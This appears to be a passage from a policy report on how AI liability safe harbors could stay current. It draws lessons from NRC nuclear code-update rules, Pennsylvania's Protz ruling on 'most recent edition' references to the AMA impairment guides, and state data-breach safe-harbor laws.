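The plant may update sooner than these maximums. It can move to the latest adopted edition at the start of any interval without the NRC's approval, but needs approval to do so at other times. The NRC can also order extra inspections outside ASME's schedule, and the 12-year code case does not let plants postpone them. The plant keeps inspecting its welds throughout, even as its inspection method ages.

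### The rulemakings of 2025 and 2026

While plants gained more time to update, the NRC sped up its approval of code cases. In September 2025 it issued a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless someone submits a significant adverse comment. The rule took effect in January 2026 and approved a batch of code cases that the agency considered uncontroversial and that needed no conditions. Some of them were published with supplements to the 2023 edition, so plants could use them about a year before the NRC was expected to adopt the edition itself.

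In February 2026, the NRC proposed adopting the 2023 edition. It called the proposal "a deregulatory action of high interest for stakeholders" and estimated net savings of $9.5 million to $11.7 million. A newer edition can thus be both better and cheaper to follow, which gives plants a reason to update voluntarily.

A much larger proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed in July. It would let plants request alternatives to any requirement in 10 CFR 50.55a. Plants can already do this for most of that section, including the inspection and testing rules, so the proposal would probably change little for code updates. It would also delete a footnote that still cites a 1974 electrical standard to explain a term.

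The proposal would also lengthen license renewals from 20 years to 40, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and this change could matter more. If a plant adopted a new edition on the first day of a 40-year renewal, the old rule would require three more updates before the license expired, while the 2024 rule might require only one.

An executive order of April 2025 told the NRC to add sunset clauses to its regulations, but the agency found that it could not do so for most of them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. Some fell outside the order, and the agency needed others to protect public health and safety. A legislature can put an expiry date on an AI liability shield without ending a safety rule, because the expiry removes the company's protection rather than the public's.

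### What an AI shield could borrow

An AI safe harbor modeled on the NRC's system would require companies to move to newer editions of the standard. A public agency would also check each edition before it gained legal force, so a standards committee with industry members could not quietly weaken the legal test. That check would matter in cases like the dispute over pipe fittings. But the agency would need staff who understood the standard well enough to disagree with the committee.

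The nuclear update schedule would be too slow for AI. If a standards body added the hidden-command test to its 2025 edition and the agency took three years to adopt it, Larkfield could keep its defense without running the test until at least mid-2029. With ten-year intervals and an unlucky update date, it could do so until 2039. At its past pace, Anthropic would issue about nine versions of its safety policy during the agency's review alone.

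The NRC can defend long intervals between code updates because plants keep the same vessels and pipes for decades and new editions change little. AI developers replace their models much more often, and attackers look for new weaknesses. An AI regulator that compared two editions of a standard published two years apart would probably find safety-significant differences.

A faster version would need a deadline for the agency as well as the companies. The direct final rule for code cases suggests that four months can be enough for uncontroversial changes, not counting the technical review beforehand. Legislators might also prefer one switching date for all companies. The NRC's staggered dates make sense for plants with their own inspection calendars, but two AI companies selling similar products could face different legal tests for years because their intervals began at different times.

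## A Pennsylvania law that adopted future editions in advance

The NRC reviews each new edition of ASME's codes before requiring plants to follow it, and federal rules let it incorporate only dated editions. In 1996, Pennsylvania's legislature instead required doctors to rate injured workers under "the most recent edition" of a private guide, thereby adopting future editions without review. This dynamic reference stayed in effect for 21 years, until the state's supreme court struck it down.

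The guide was the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, which doctors use to express a lasting injury as a percentage. Once a worker had received 104 weeks of benefits for total disability, the employer could demand a rating. If the rating was 50% or more, the law presumed that the worker was totally disabled, and the benefits continued. If it was lower, the employer could move the worker to partial disability. WorkCompWriter's *PA Court Says “Protz-Fix” is Constitutionally OK* (2019) explains that the weekly payment then stayed the same but ended after 500 weeks, or about nine and a half years. The cap was a liability shield in the broad sense, because it limited what employers owed a worker with a low enough rating.

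### How a new edition could change a worker's benefits

The Fourth Edition was current when the law passed. The AMA published the Fifth in 2001 and the Sixth in 2008, and doctors in Pennsylvania had to switch each time, even though the legislature had not voted on either one.

Two cases from other states show how much the edition can matter. Jesus Gutierrez, a worker in Arizona, hurt his back in 2007 and recovered from the resulting nerve problem. His surgeon rated him 5% impaired under the Fifth Edition. The insurer's doctor used the Sixth, which gives no rating for this kind of nerve problem once it has resolved, and found no permanent impairment. In *Hill v. American Medical Response* (2018), a Supreme Court of Oklahoma case, one doctor rated a paramedic's injured shoulder under both editions and found 31.8% impairment under the Fifth and 8% whole-person impairment under the Sixth.

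Suppose a Pennsylvania worker's injury was rated at 55% under the Fifth Edition and 45% under the Sixth. Her benefits had no fixed end date if the doctor examined her before the Sixth Edition was published, but her employer could limit them to 500 weeks if he examined her afterwards, even though neither her injury nor the statute had changed.

### Why the whole section fell

Mary Ann Protz injured her knee in 2007 while working for the Derry Area School District. In 2011 a doctor rated her 10% impaired under the Sixth Edition, and the district asked to move her to partial disability. She argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed its power to the AMA. Her rating was so low that she might have fallen below 50% under any edition, but her argument did not depend on how another edition would have rated her.

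The Pennsylvania Supreme Court agreed with her in June 2017. Its majority opinion in *Mary Ann Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (Derry Area School District)* starts from the state constitution, which gives all legislative power to the General Assembly. Under the nondelegation doctrine, the legislature may let others carry out a law only if it makes the basic policy choices itself and sets adequate standards to guide and restrain those who carry it out. The court also looks for procedural safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

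Justice David Wecht, writing for the majority, found none of these. The legislature had not said how generous or strict the ratings should be, so the AMA could write a formula that put nearly every worker above 50%, or nearly every worker below it. It could revise the guide every ten years or every ten weeks. The law did not require the AMA to hold hearings, take comments or give reasons that a court could review. Wecht added that the court had no reason to think the AMA had abused this freedom, but that its good conduct could not fix the flaw in the law.

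The school district replied that a licensed, practicing doctor stood between the AMA and the worker. Wecht answered that the doctor had to follow the guide and so could not restrain the AMA. The district also argued that the legislature had made a policy choice to use the latest medical knowledge. Wecht thought this was circular, since any legislature that gives its power away has chosen to do so. He also doubted that the guide contained only medical knowledge, citing a law review article that found impairment ratings rest largely on value judgments.

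A lower court had held that the AMA's private status was enough to make the law unconstitutional. Wecht shared some of its concern, because voters cannot hold a private association to account, but he left the question open. In his view, the law would have failed even if the AMA had been a government body. In his closest precedent, decided a year earlier, the court had struck down a public commission's power to suspend parts of the state's school code.

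The court then had to decide what would remain of the law. The lower court had sent Protz's case back for a rating under the Fourth Edition, the one in force in 1996. Wecht refused to read the statute that way, because the legislature had named the Fourth Edition in other sections and could have done so here. He also could not delete the references to the guide, because "degree of impairment" would then have no definite meaning. The court therefore struck down the whole section. LexisNexis' *Pennsylvania* (2017) reported that in August a lower court found no other provision that let employers change a worker's benefits based on an impairment rating. Employers had no such procedure until the legislature acted, 16 months after the court struck down the section.

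### The case for following current medicine

Justice Max Baer (2017) dissented in *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)*. He argued that the legislature had delegated the first assessment of each worker to doctors, and had not delegated any lawmaking power to the AMA. It had also decided that these doctors should be certified specialists in active practice and that they should use a uniform, objective and current standard. Baer agreed with a lower-court judge who found it "hard to see what other basic policy choices remain to be made".

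Baer also argued that medical science changes and that a legislature may lack the resources to write its own impairment standards, let alone revise them. He thought the ruling protected no constitutional interest and would make ratings less accurate. He also worried about the ruling's effect on the many other Pennsylvania statutes that refer to current standards from outside bodies.

Baer had a strong case about the practical consequences, as the legislature's response soon showed. His view of the guide as a neutral medical standard is harder to accept. Whether a resolved nerve problem should still count as a permanent impairment, as in Gutierrez's case, seems to be partly a question of what society should pay for. AI standards also mix technical and policy questions. Engineers can establish whether a test detects hidden commands, but how many failures a company may tolerate before selling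 the product is a policy choice.

### A named edition, upheld again and again

In October 2018 the legislature replaced the section with Act 111, which specifies the Sixth Edition, second printing, from April 2009. The act also lowers the threshold from 50% to 35%, so fewer workers fall below it. In a case from Pennsylvania Courts (2024), an employer had moved a worker to partial disability in 2010 on a rating of 36%, which is above the new threshold.

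Unions and injured workers challenged the new law too. The state labor federation argued that the legislature had again delegated its power to the AMA. A state appeals court rejected the argument in 2019 because the legislature had adopted an existing document and so had made the policy choice itself. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court affirmed in 2020 with a brief order. Workers have kept bringing similar challenges, and the appeals court has rejected them in dozens of decisions since 2022.

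In *Sherri M. Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, Judge Patricia McCullough (2026) rejected another challenge in August 2026. Connelly had injured her wrist in 1994, and a doctor rated her 5% impaired in 2023. In the court's summary, she argued that the named edition "may become outdated or obsolete". The court declined to revisit its earlier rulings. It also rejected her claims that the law could not apply to older injuries and that legislators had passed it improperly.

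Protz had complained that the standard could change without a vote, and Connelly's objection was the reverse. The standard now changes only if legislators vote to change it, so if they do nothing, doctors will keep using a 2009 printing indefinitely. This is the same kind of fixed reference that left OSHA with its 1971 limits. The courts accept it because legislators chose the edition, and they do not consider whether it is still good medicine.

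### States that kept similar references

*Protz* binds only Pennsylvania. At least seven other states had comparable wording when the court decided the case, according to WorkCompWriter's *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of “Most Recent” AMA Guides* (2017). Several of those states' courts have been more lenient toward such wording.

New Mexico's supreme court upheld a reference to "the most recent edition" of the AMA's guide. Virginia Madrid, a nurse, had hurt her back catching a falling patient. Her rating under the guide was zero, which ruled out further benefits, although she still had pain and her doctor told her not to lift heavy loads. Chief Justice Joseph Baca (1996), in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hosp*, found no delegation. He pointed to the expertise of the guide's authors, the complexity of the subject, the number of states that used the guide and the difficulty of writing a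 substitute. He also noted that doctors and judges kept some discretion in applying it. Because the AMA had written the guide for many purposes, he did not see its revisions as attempts to make law for New Mexico.

Madrid and another worker also complained that two people injured on the same day could be rated under different editions if one recovered more slowly. Baca replied that a slow-healing worker should benefit from current medicine. That reply assumes each edition improves on the last, which the workers in the Arizona and Oklahoma cases might dispute.

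Arizona's supreme court reached a similar result for a narrower reason in *Jesus Gutierrez v. The Industrial Commission of Arizona* (2011). Chief Justice Rebecca White Berch read "most recent edition" as the latest one at the time of the rating. She upheld the rule because its wording, that doctors "should" use the guide "if applicable", allowed a judge to rely on other evidence. She warned that a mandatory reference to future standards might be an improper delegation, and cited a 1978 Arizona decision that had applied that principle even to future federal rules.

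Other courts have upheld a reference by reading it as static. Oklahoma's law required the "current edition". According to Midpage's *Hill v. American Medical Response*, a divided court upheld use of the Sixth Edition, reading the phrase to mean the edition in force when the legislature passed the law. North Dakota's supreme court had read the same phrase the same way in 1997. WorkCompWriter's *Oklahoma High Court OKs Use of Current Edition of AMA Guides* (2018) therefore describes the conflict with *Protz* as superficial. WorkCompWriter's *Kansas Supreme Court Says Use of 6th Edition of AMA Guides is Constitutional* (2021) reported that the Kansas court upheld a law naming the Sixth Edition by treating the guide as a "guideline" and not a "mandate".

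The closest precedent for AI is a Michigan case, because it concerned a liability shield. A 1995 law protected drug makers from product liability if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and its label. People who said that diet drugs had injured them argued that the law let a federal agency decide who could sue in Michigan. Justice Clifford Taylor (2003), in *Tamara Taylor v. Gate Pharmaceuticals*, disagreed, reasoning that the FDA approves drugs for its own reasons and the legislature had merely attached a legal consequence to that approval, as it does when it refers to official weights and measures.

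Justice Marilyn Kelly objected that the Naval Observatory's standard for measuring time is likely to stay the same, whereas the FDA's standards for safety and efficacy change. She argued that once they changed, the FDA was making policy for Michigan that the state's legislators had never considered. Taylor replied that stability was not part of the test. He also noted that the shield depended on the drug's status when it left the maker's control, so a later withdrawal of approval would not affect drugs already sold. The Michigan Legislature has since removed the shield, according to its *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410*.

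| State and year | Author of the standard | Reference | Must the decision-maker follow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, 1996 | Private | Most recent edition | Yes, with some discretion | Upheld as dynamic |
| Michigan, 2003 | Federal agency | Approval when the drug was sold | Yes | Upheld |
| Arizona, 2011 | Private | Most recent edition | No | Upheld as dynamic |
| Pennsylvania, 2017 | Private | Most recent edition | Yes | Whole section struck down |
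| Oklahoma, 2018 | Private | Current edition | Yes | Upheld as static |
| Pennsylvania, 2019 | Private | One named printing | Yes | Upheld |

Whether a private or public body writes the standard therefore does not settle whether the law is valid. It matters more whether the people deciding a case may depart from the standard. The Arizona ruling rested entirely on that discretion and the New Mexico ruling partly on it, while in Pennsylvania Wecht stressed that doctors had none. New Mexico's law, like Pennsylvania's, did not have a state official review new editions, so courts do not always require a review. But in Pennsylvania, a real review might have supplied the policy choices and safeguards that Wecht found missing.

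### An AI defense under the same tests

Suppose a state law refers to the latest version of NIST's AI framework, as Texas's does, and gives Larkfield an affirmative defense for following it. Ana Ortiz, the tenant whom Larkfield's agent injured, would have a strong reason to challenge the law, because Larkfield's compliance would defeat her claim.

Ortiz would have a good argument in a court that followed *Protz*. The state's legislators chose NIST to write the standard but did not decide how much risk a developer may accept, and no state official approves new versions. NIST is a public body that takes comments on its drafts, which addresses part of Wecht's objection. But it is a federal agency, so a state legislature cannot give it instructions or dismiss its staff. In Arizona, Ortiz could also cite the 1978 decision on future federal rules.

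The state would probably rely on the Michigan case and argue that NIST writes its framework for its own purposes. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA had examined the particular drugs and found them safe and effective, while NIST would not have examined Larkfield's agent. Taylor himself distinguished a law that attaches consequences to an agency's finding from one that imports another jurisdiction's standard as a rule. A defense tied to a framework looks more like a law that imports a standard.

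The argument from independent purposes would be even weaker if the defense depended on Larkfield's own safety policy, because the company would be writing the test that decides whether it is protected. An industry committee falls somewhere in between. Its members may start without lawsuits in mind, but once several states attach a defense to the committee's standard, they will know that each revision affects their employers' liability.

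Supporters of a voluntary defense could say that it is safer than a binding duty because a company that dislikes the new version of the framework can ignore it and defend itself under ordinary negligence law. This is a reasonable answer to a company that complains about the framework, but not to Ortiz, who did not choose it. If Larkfield proves compliance, the jury cannot set the framework aside the way an Arizona judge can set aside the AMA's guide.

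The Pennsylvania law was likewise voluntary only for the employer, who did not have to demand a rating. Protz's employer waited years to demand one. The court still struck the law down, because the worker was bound by the result. A rebuttable presumption would be easier to defend than an affirmative defense, as long as the statute left the jury free to depart from the framework.

A ruling against the reference could also hurt companies. If the court struck down the whole defense, Larkfield might lose protection it had paid for over several years. A court that followed Oklahoma's approach would keep the defense but limit it to the version in force when the law passed, so a company that had moved to a newer version might no longer qualify.

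### Drafting repairs

The most direct way to satisfy *Protz* is to require official approval of each new edition. A state agency would publish the edition, take comments and decide, under criteria in the statute, whether to accept all or part of it. Pennsylvania's building code, which draws on codes from the private International Code Council, provides a model. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Regulations and Statutes*, a 2011 law requires a state advisory council to hold three public hearings on each new set of codes and to report, within 12 months of publication, which portions the state should adopt.

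The agency's approval has to be more than a formality. In 2022 a Pennsylvania court used the nondelegation doctrine to block a state department's building accessibility rules, according to the law firm Babst Calland. The department's approval was not enough because the legislature had directed it to adopt certain standards from the same private body. Alaska requires a lighter review of the AMA's guide. Its workers' compensation board must meet in public within 90 days of a new edition to choose its effective date. This lets the board set the grace period, but it is unclear whether the board also has control over the content.

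Review adds to the update lag. In the Larkfield example, the lag was four years under a dynamic reference and six under a static one. A 12-month review with a firm deadline would lengthen the four-year lag to five. Without a deadline, the agency could leave an old edition in place indefinitely.

Having a government body write the standard would answer the objection that nobody can hold a private association to account, and would keep companies from writing rules that benefit them. It would not be enough in Pennsylvania, where the court said that a government author would not have changed the result. The safest choice would be a state agency working under criteria in the statute, but few states have staff who could write and maintain a standard for frontier models. For most states, reviewing NIST's work is more realistic than replacing it.

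Legislators can also name a fallback edition in case a court strikes down the dynamic reference. If the 1996 law had said that the Fourth Edition would then apply, Wecht could have replaced the words he removed with a definite standard, and the rest of the section might have survived. For AI, a fallback would spare companies a sudden loss of protection, but the shield would then be static. If the fallback expired, perhaps two years after the ruling, legislators would have time to approve a newer edition, and the protection would end if they did not.

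## State data-breach defenses with a one-year update deadline

Ohio's 2018 data-breach law also adopts future editions in advance, without the kind of official review that might have saved Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law. But when the publisher of a listed cybersecurity framework revises it, companies relying on it have one year to follow the revision or lose their defense. Several other states have since passed similar laws, some with shorter or looser deadlines.

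### What a company has to prove

The defense appears in the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018). Almost any organization that handles personal information can use it, including nonprofits and state universities. To qualify, an organization must have and follow a written cybersecurity program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The scale of the program should fit the organization's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. The program must also "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework.

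The full chapter, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, offers three ways to meet that last requirement:

- The company can follow one or more of six private or government frameworks. They include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two sets of more detailed NIST publications (SP 800-171 and SP 800-53), the Center for Internet Security's critical security controls (the CIS controls) and the international ISO/IEC 27000 family.
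- A regulated company can follow the security requirements of a listed federal law, such as the one on health records.
- A company can follow the payment card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS) together with one of the six frameworks.

A company that proves all this has an affirmative defense to any tort claim alleging that inadequate security led to a data breach. Tort claims include negligence and invasion of privacy but not breach of contract, and people who sue over breaches often bring both tort and contract claims. In *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (Ohio Court of Claims, 2025), for example, lottery players whose data had been exposed sued for negligence, breach of an implied contract, and unjust enrichment. Ohio's defense would not have applied to the contract claim even if the lottery had proved every element.

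The chapter does not explain how closely a program has to match a framework. Its section on "reasonable conformance" is circular, because a program reasonably conforms if it reasonably conforms to the current version of something on the list. A judge or jury would have to decide how many gaps disqualify a program.

The defense also requires that the program be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards" to the data, which leaves some room for evidence of newer practices. If a company had no protection against an attack that security experts had been warning about for two years, a plaintiff could argue that the program did not meet this requirement, even if the framework did not mention the attack. Ohio's defense is therefore less rigid than the one in the Larkfield example, where the newer test had no effect. The size of the difference depends on how courts read "designed",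 since a company can design a program against a threat and still do it badly.

### From version 1.1 to version 2.0

NIST released its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. NIST (2018) published version 1.1 on April 16, 2018, about six months before Ohio's law took effect. NIST (2024) released version 2.0 on February 26, 2024. The new version extended the framework from critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power plants, to all organizations, and gave more attention to suppliers. It also added a sixth function, Govern, to the existing five (Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). Govern covers how an organization makes and carries out decisions about cybersecurity.

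Ohio's deadline runs from the publication date stated in the revision, so companies that relied on the framework had until February 26, 2025 to move to version 2.0. No legislator or state agency had to act, whereas a new nuclear inspection code does not bind plants until the NRC adopts it.

The update lag was still long, because NIST had left version 1.1 in place for almost six years. If security engineers had discovered a better practice just after that version was published, NIST might not have required it until version 2.0.

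| Part of the update lag | Length |
|---|---|
| NIST revises the framework | 5 years, 10 months |
| Ohio adopts the revision | None |
| Grace period | 1 year |
| Total | 6 years, 10 months |

The lag would be shorter for a practice discovered later. HSToday describes version 2.0 as the result of a two-year effort, so a practice engineers discovered at its start would have a lag of about three years. Halving Ohio's grace period would have taken only six months off either figure. If NIST had never revised the framework, version 1.1 would have remained current, and companies could have relied on it indefinitely, since the law has no sunset clause.

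These figures may overstate the harm. According to HSToday, the main changes in version 2.0 were not major shifts in cybersecurity best practice. The framework also organizes security work under broad functions and leaves much of the technical detail to other documents, including NIST's own catalog of controls, SP 800-53. A company can therefore adopt a better technique without waiting for a new version. But for the same reason, a new version may not require a company to give up a bad technique, and in that case the one-year deadline does not end the protection for using it.

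Ohio's statute also does not specify the date on which a company must have conformed. If attackers stole a company's data in January 2025, when version 1.1 was still sufficient, and the victims sued in 2026, a court would probably apply the deadline as it stood at the time of the breach, which is the date Utah and Texas specify in their laws.

The other question is whether Ohio's statute still covers the framework now that NIST has renamed it. The statute lists the "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity", the title of the first two versions, which NIST dropped when it widened the framework's scope. Texas used the old title in its 2025 law, more than a year after the change. A court would probably treat version 2.0 as a revision of the same document, because NIST presents it as one. But a dynamic reference depends on the publisher keeping the document recognizable,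 and a more thorough reorganization could leave companies unsure which document to follow.

### When companies combine frameworks

Many companies follow more than one framework. A retailer might use the CIS controls for its computers, PCI DSS for card payments and ISO/IEC 27001 to satisfy business customers. If the publishers revise two or more of these, Ohio gives the company until one year after the latest publication date to conform to all the revisions. Legislators presumably wanted to let companies rewrite their programs once instead of several times. But they did not limit how far apart the revisions can be, so each new revision could postpone the deadline for earlier ones.

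The publication dates from 2021 and 2022 show how this could work for the retailer.

| Revision | Published | Deadline on its own | Deadline for all revisions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS controls, version 8 | May 2021 | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| PCI DSS, version 4.0 | March 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27001, 2022 edition | October 2022 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Because each revision appeared before the previous deadline had passed, the retailer could put off complying with version 8 of the CIS controls until October 2023, 17 months longer than a company that followed only those controls. The postponements could have ended then. Even if the retailer had also followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, version 2.0 came out four months too late to extend the deadline.

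The effect was smaller in 2024. NIST published a revision of SP 800-171 in May, and the Center for Internet Security published version 8.1 of its controls in June. A company that combined both with the Cybersecurity Framework had until June 2025 to adopt version 2.0 of the framework, about four months longer than a company that used the framework alone.

Staggered revisions can thus delay the deadline by a year or more. They could delay it forever only if the publishers of a company's frameworks together issued at least one revision every year. That is plausible for a company whose combination includes the ISO/IEC 27000 family, because the family consists of dozens of documents that ISO revises at different times. If a revision of any one document counts as a revision of the family, the company might almost never reach its deadline. The statute does not specify whether it counts, or whether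 a minor update such as version 8.1 is a "final revision".

Read literally, the clause could even restore a defense that a company had already lost. Suppose a company missed the February 2025 deadline for NIST's framework, and the publisher of its second framework issued a revision that August. Two of its frameworks would then have been revised, and the deadline for both would be August 2026. A judge would have good reason to reject this result and apply the clause only to companies whose deadline had not yet passed.

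All of this is an interpretation of the statute's wording. Two law-firm comparisons of the state laws, Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) and Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024), do not discuss the clause, and no court seems to have applied it. Conforming to a framework is expensive, so few companies would adopt one just to gain time. But some frameworks overlap. ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018) describes SP 800-171 as ostensibly a slimmer version of SP 800-53, so a company that already follows SP 800-53 could probably add SP 800-171 cheaply.

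Utah and Connecticut avoid the problem by giving each revision its own deadline. Ohio could also keep its combined deadline and add a maximum, such as 18 months from the earliest revision.

### Other states' versions

| State and year | Time to follow a revision | What the law blocks | Stated exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | One year, or one year after the latest of several revisions | Tort claims over inadequate security | None |
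| Utah, 2021 | One year | Claims over inadequate security, response or notification | Known threats that the company did not address in a reasonable time |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Six months | Punitive damages in tort cases | Gross negligence; wilful or wanton conduct |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No framework to follow | Liability in class actions | Gross negligence; willful and wanton misconduct |
| Texas, 2025 | One year, or the standard's own implementation date if later | Exemplary (punitive) damages against firms with fewer than 250 employees | None |

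Utah's exclusion for known threats is the most useful addition for keeping a shield current. The Utah Code's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) denies the defense to a company that had "actual notice" of a threat, did not take known remedial steps in a reasonable time, and suffered a breach because of that threat. Suppose a researcher tells a retailer that one of its servers has a serious flaw for which the software's maker has already released a fix. The retailer waits eight months to install it, and attackers use the flaw to steal customer records. In Utah, the customers could defeat the defense by showing that eight months was too long. In Ohio, they would have to find a failure in the retailer's security program itself, such as ignoring its own rules on installing fixes.

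This exclusion can shorten the update lag from years to weeks, because the protection no longer lasts until a standards body acts. But a company that avoids learning about threats keeps its defense. Utah's legislators partly addressed this weakness by providing that a risk assessment does not count as actual notice, so a company can look for flaws without creating evidence that would make it lose its defense. But it can also find a flaw through its own assessment, leave it unfixed and still claim protection, unless someone else warns it.

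Utah's list of frameworks also differs from Ohio's. Wilson Elser's comparison gives the two states the same list, but the Utah Code omits NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A Utah company that follows only that framework would have to qualify another way, such as by having a "reasonable security program". The company designs this program itself, trains its staff, assesses its risks and adjusts its practices as circumstances change. This option does not rely on an edition of an outside framework that could go out of date, but it gives the company less certainty.

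When the government amends a data security regulation, Utah gives companies a "reasonable amount of time" to comply instead of one year, depending partly on how urgent the amendment is. A company might have a few weeks to respond to a severe new threat and much longer to reorganize its paperwork. This makes more sense than a single period for every change, although companies can't be sure of the deadline in advance.

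Hinshaw's *Connecticut Cybersecurity Bill Prohibiting Punitive Damages for Businesses Advances in State Legislature* reported that Connecticut's lawmakers began with a full affirmative defense and narrowed it to a bar on punitive damages. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021), breach victims can still recover compensation for their losses, so an outdated framework harms their claims less than it would under a full defense. The narrower shield also gives companies a weak incentive to adopt the standards. Connecticut courts generally reserve punitive damages for reckless or wanton conduct, which the act already excludes from protection, so the shield may give companies little extra protection.

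In Texas, a plaintiff generally has to prove fraud, malice or gross negligence to win exemplary damages. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) has no exclusion for gross negligence, so its protection from these damages matters mainly to companies that a jury would otherwise punish for gross negligence. Such a company could still fail to qualify, because it would have to show that it had maintained a proper program at the time of the breach.

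Texas's longer grace period addresses a conflict between legal and industry deadlines. The payment card industry allowed companies to use version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS until March 2024, two years after it published version 4.0. Ohio's deadline for a company with no other revised frameworks was a year earlier, in March 2023. Texas lets companies wait until the implementation date in the updated standard if that date is more than a year after publication. However, this lets the publisher extend the grace period without limit. The extension also does not cover PCI DSS, because Texas lists it separately and gives companies no time to update to a new version.

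Iowa and Tennessee rely less on published standards. Iowa's 2023 law requires a company to follow a framework and also to spend at least as much on cybersecurity as its "maximum probable loss", which Wilson Elser explains as the possible damage multiplied by its probability. In Quinn Emanuel's example, a company that expects $5 million in probable losses must spend $5 million, and the firm thinks this will make the law much less useful. The required spending rises with the threat without any revision by a standards body, but it depends on the company's own estimate. Tennessee's law names no framework, so it has no edition to become obsolete, but it also gives companies no particular reason to improve their security beyond avoiding gross negligence.

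### Little evidence of use

Ohio's defense has been available for eight years, but no published ruling seems to have decided whether a company's program qualified for it. Counsel Stack, a legal research service, lists two 2025 decisions as related to the Ohio Revised Code section that creates the defense. Neither outcome is much evidence that the defense ends lawsuits quickly.

In one case, the Ohio Lottery Commission asked the Ohio Court of Claims to dismiss a suit by lottery players, arguing that it had sovereign immunity and that the players lacked standing and had failed to state a valid claim. The court granted the motion and held that it had no jurisdiction over the tort claims, so it did not need to decide whether the commission's security program conformed to a framework.

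The other decision is *Giddings v. CBIZ*, in which employees of CBIZ's clients sued the benefits company after a cyberattack. A federal court in Ohio dismissed several of their claims but let the negligence claim continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). Ohio's defense matters most for negligence claims. But because the defense depends on the company's own records and a motion to dismiss tests the plaintiffs' allegations, a company will usually have to go through expensive discovery before it can win on this ground.

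Ohio's legislative staff had expected the law to discourage some suits and help courts dispose of others more quickly. It could still have affected disputes out of public view, without producing a ruling. A company with good records might persuade victims to accept a smaller settlement, or lawyers might decide not to sue it at all. It is also possible that few companies have tried to qualify. Lawyers noted that some companies might ignore the incentive to avoid the burden of qualifying, according to a blog post quoting the reporter Victoria Hudgins (Dissent, 2021, *As States Offer Data Breach ‘Safe Harbors,’ Not All Companies Are Receptive*).

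There seems to be no study of whether these defenses led more companies to adopt frameworks or reduced breaches. Reported breaches in the United States rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, according to figures that Quinn Emanuel cites from the Identity Theft Resource Center. That rise does not show that the defenses failed, because most states had none and attacks might have increased even faster without them. The defenses' effect would also be hard to measure, since a national company usually runs one security program for all its customers.

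The nearest evidence concerns breach notification laws. From 2003 to 2018, every state began requiring companies to notify people affected by a breach, partly in the hope that bad publicity would lead to better security. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* compared changes in states with and without such a law and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. The result may not apply to safe harbors, which reward companies for work done before a breach rather than punishing them through publicity afterward. But it is a reason not to assume that a legal incentive improves security just because it was designed to.

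### Proving conformity without a certificate

Companies may hesitate partly because it is hard to know whether they qualify. ZwillGen noted in 2018 that NIST's frameworks have no standard certification process, so a company may struggle to prove that it conforms. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* made the same objection. A company can hire an auditor to review its program, but the auditor's opinion does not bind the court, and the plaintiffs can hire an expert who disagrees. The trial may then be much like an ordinary negligence case, except that the company has the burden of proof.

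This uncertainty weakens the update deadline too. A company that had done nothing about the Govern function by March 2025 could argue that it still "reasonably" conformed to version 2.0 because it carried out the other five functions well. If a jury agreed, the one-year deadline would have had little effect.

Certificates would make conformity easier to prove, but they can stay valid after the law requires conformity to a newer edition of a standard. After the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 appeared, certification bodies gave certified companies three years to switch. In early 2024, a company could therefore have held a valid certificate for the 2013 edition even though Ohio's one-year deadline for updating had passed.

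A good argument for flexible wording is that small firms cannot afford a bank's security program, so a fixed checklist might exclude the firms that most need a reason to improve. The sponsor of Texas's law stressed small firms' limited budgets, staff and expertise, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Ohio lets courts consider a company's size and resources, and *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021) notes that Utah gives companies considerable flexibility in adopting frameworks.

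Critics see the same flexibility as a loophole. In *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected*, the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse warned of a race to the bottom. ZwillGen asked why a company would choose a demanding framework when an easier one earns the same defense. Flexible wording makes a program cheaper for small firms to set up, but a firm with 15 employees may not be able to pay experts to prove at trial that its program was reasonable.

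Texas tries to solve this with requirements that rise with a firm's size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees have "simplified requirements", including password policies and staff training. Those with 20 to 99 have moderate requirements that include the most basic group of CIS controls, and those with 100 to 249 must comply with a full framework. A small firm can easily show that it had a password policy, but the statute also requires every program to conform to a recognized framework and doesn't clearly exempt the smallest firms. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* criticizes other ambiguities, such as what it means for a business to be "in" Texas, and concludes that the law does little to change businesses' risks.

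## The federal cyber threat-sharing shield that expired

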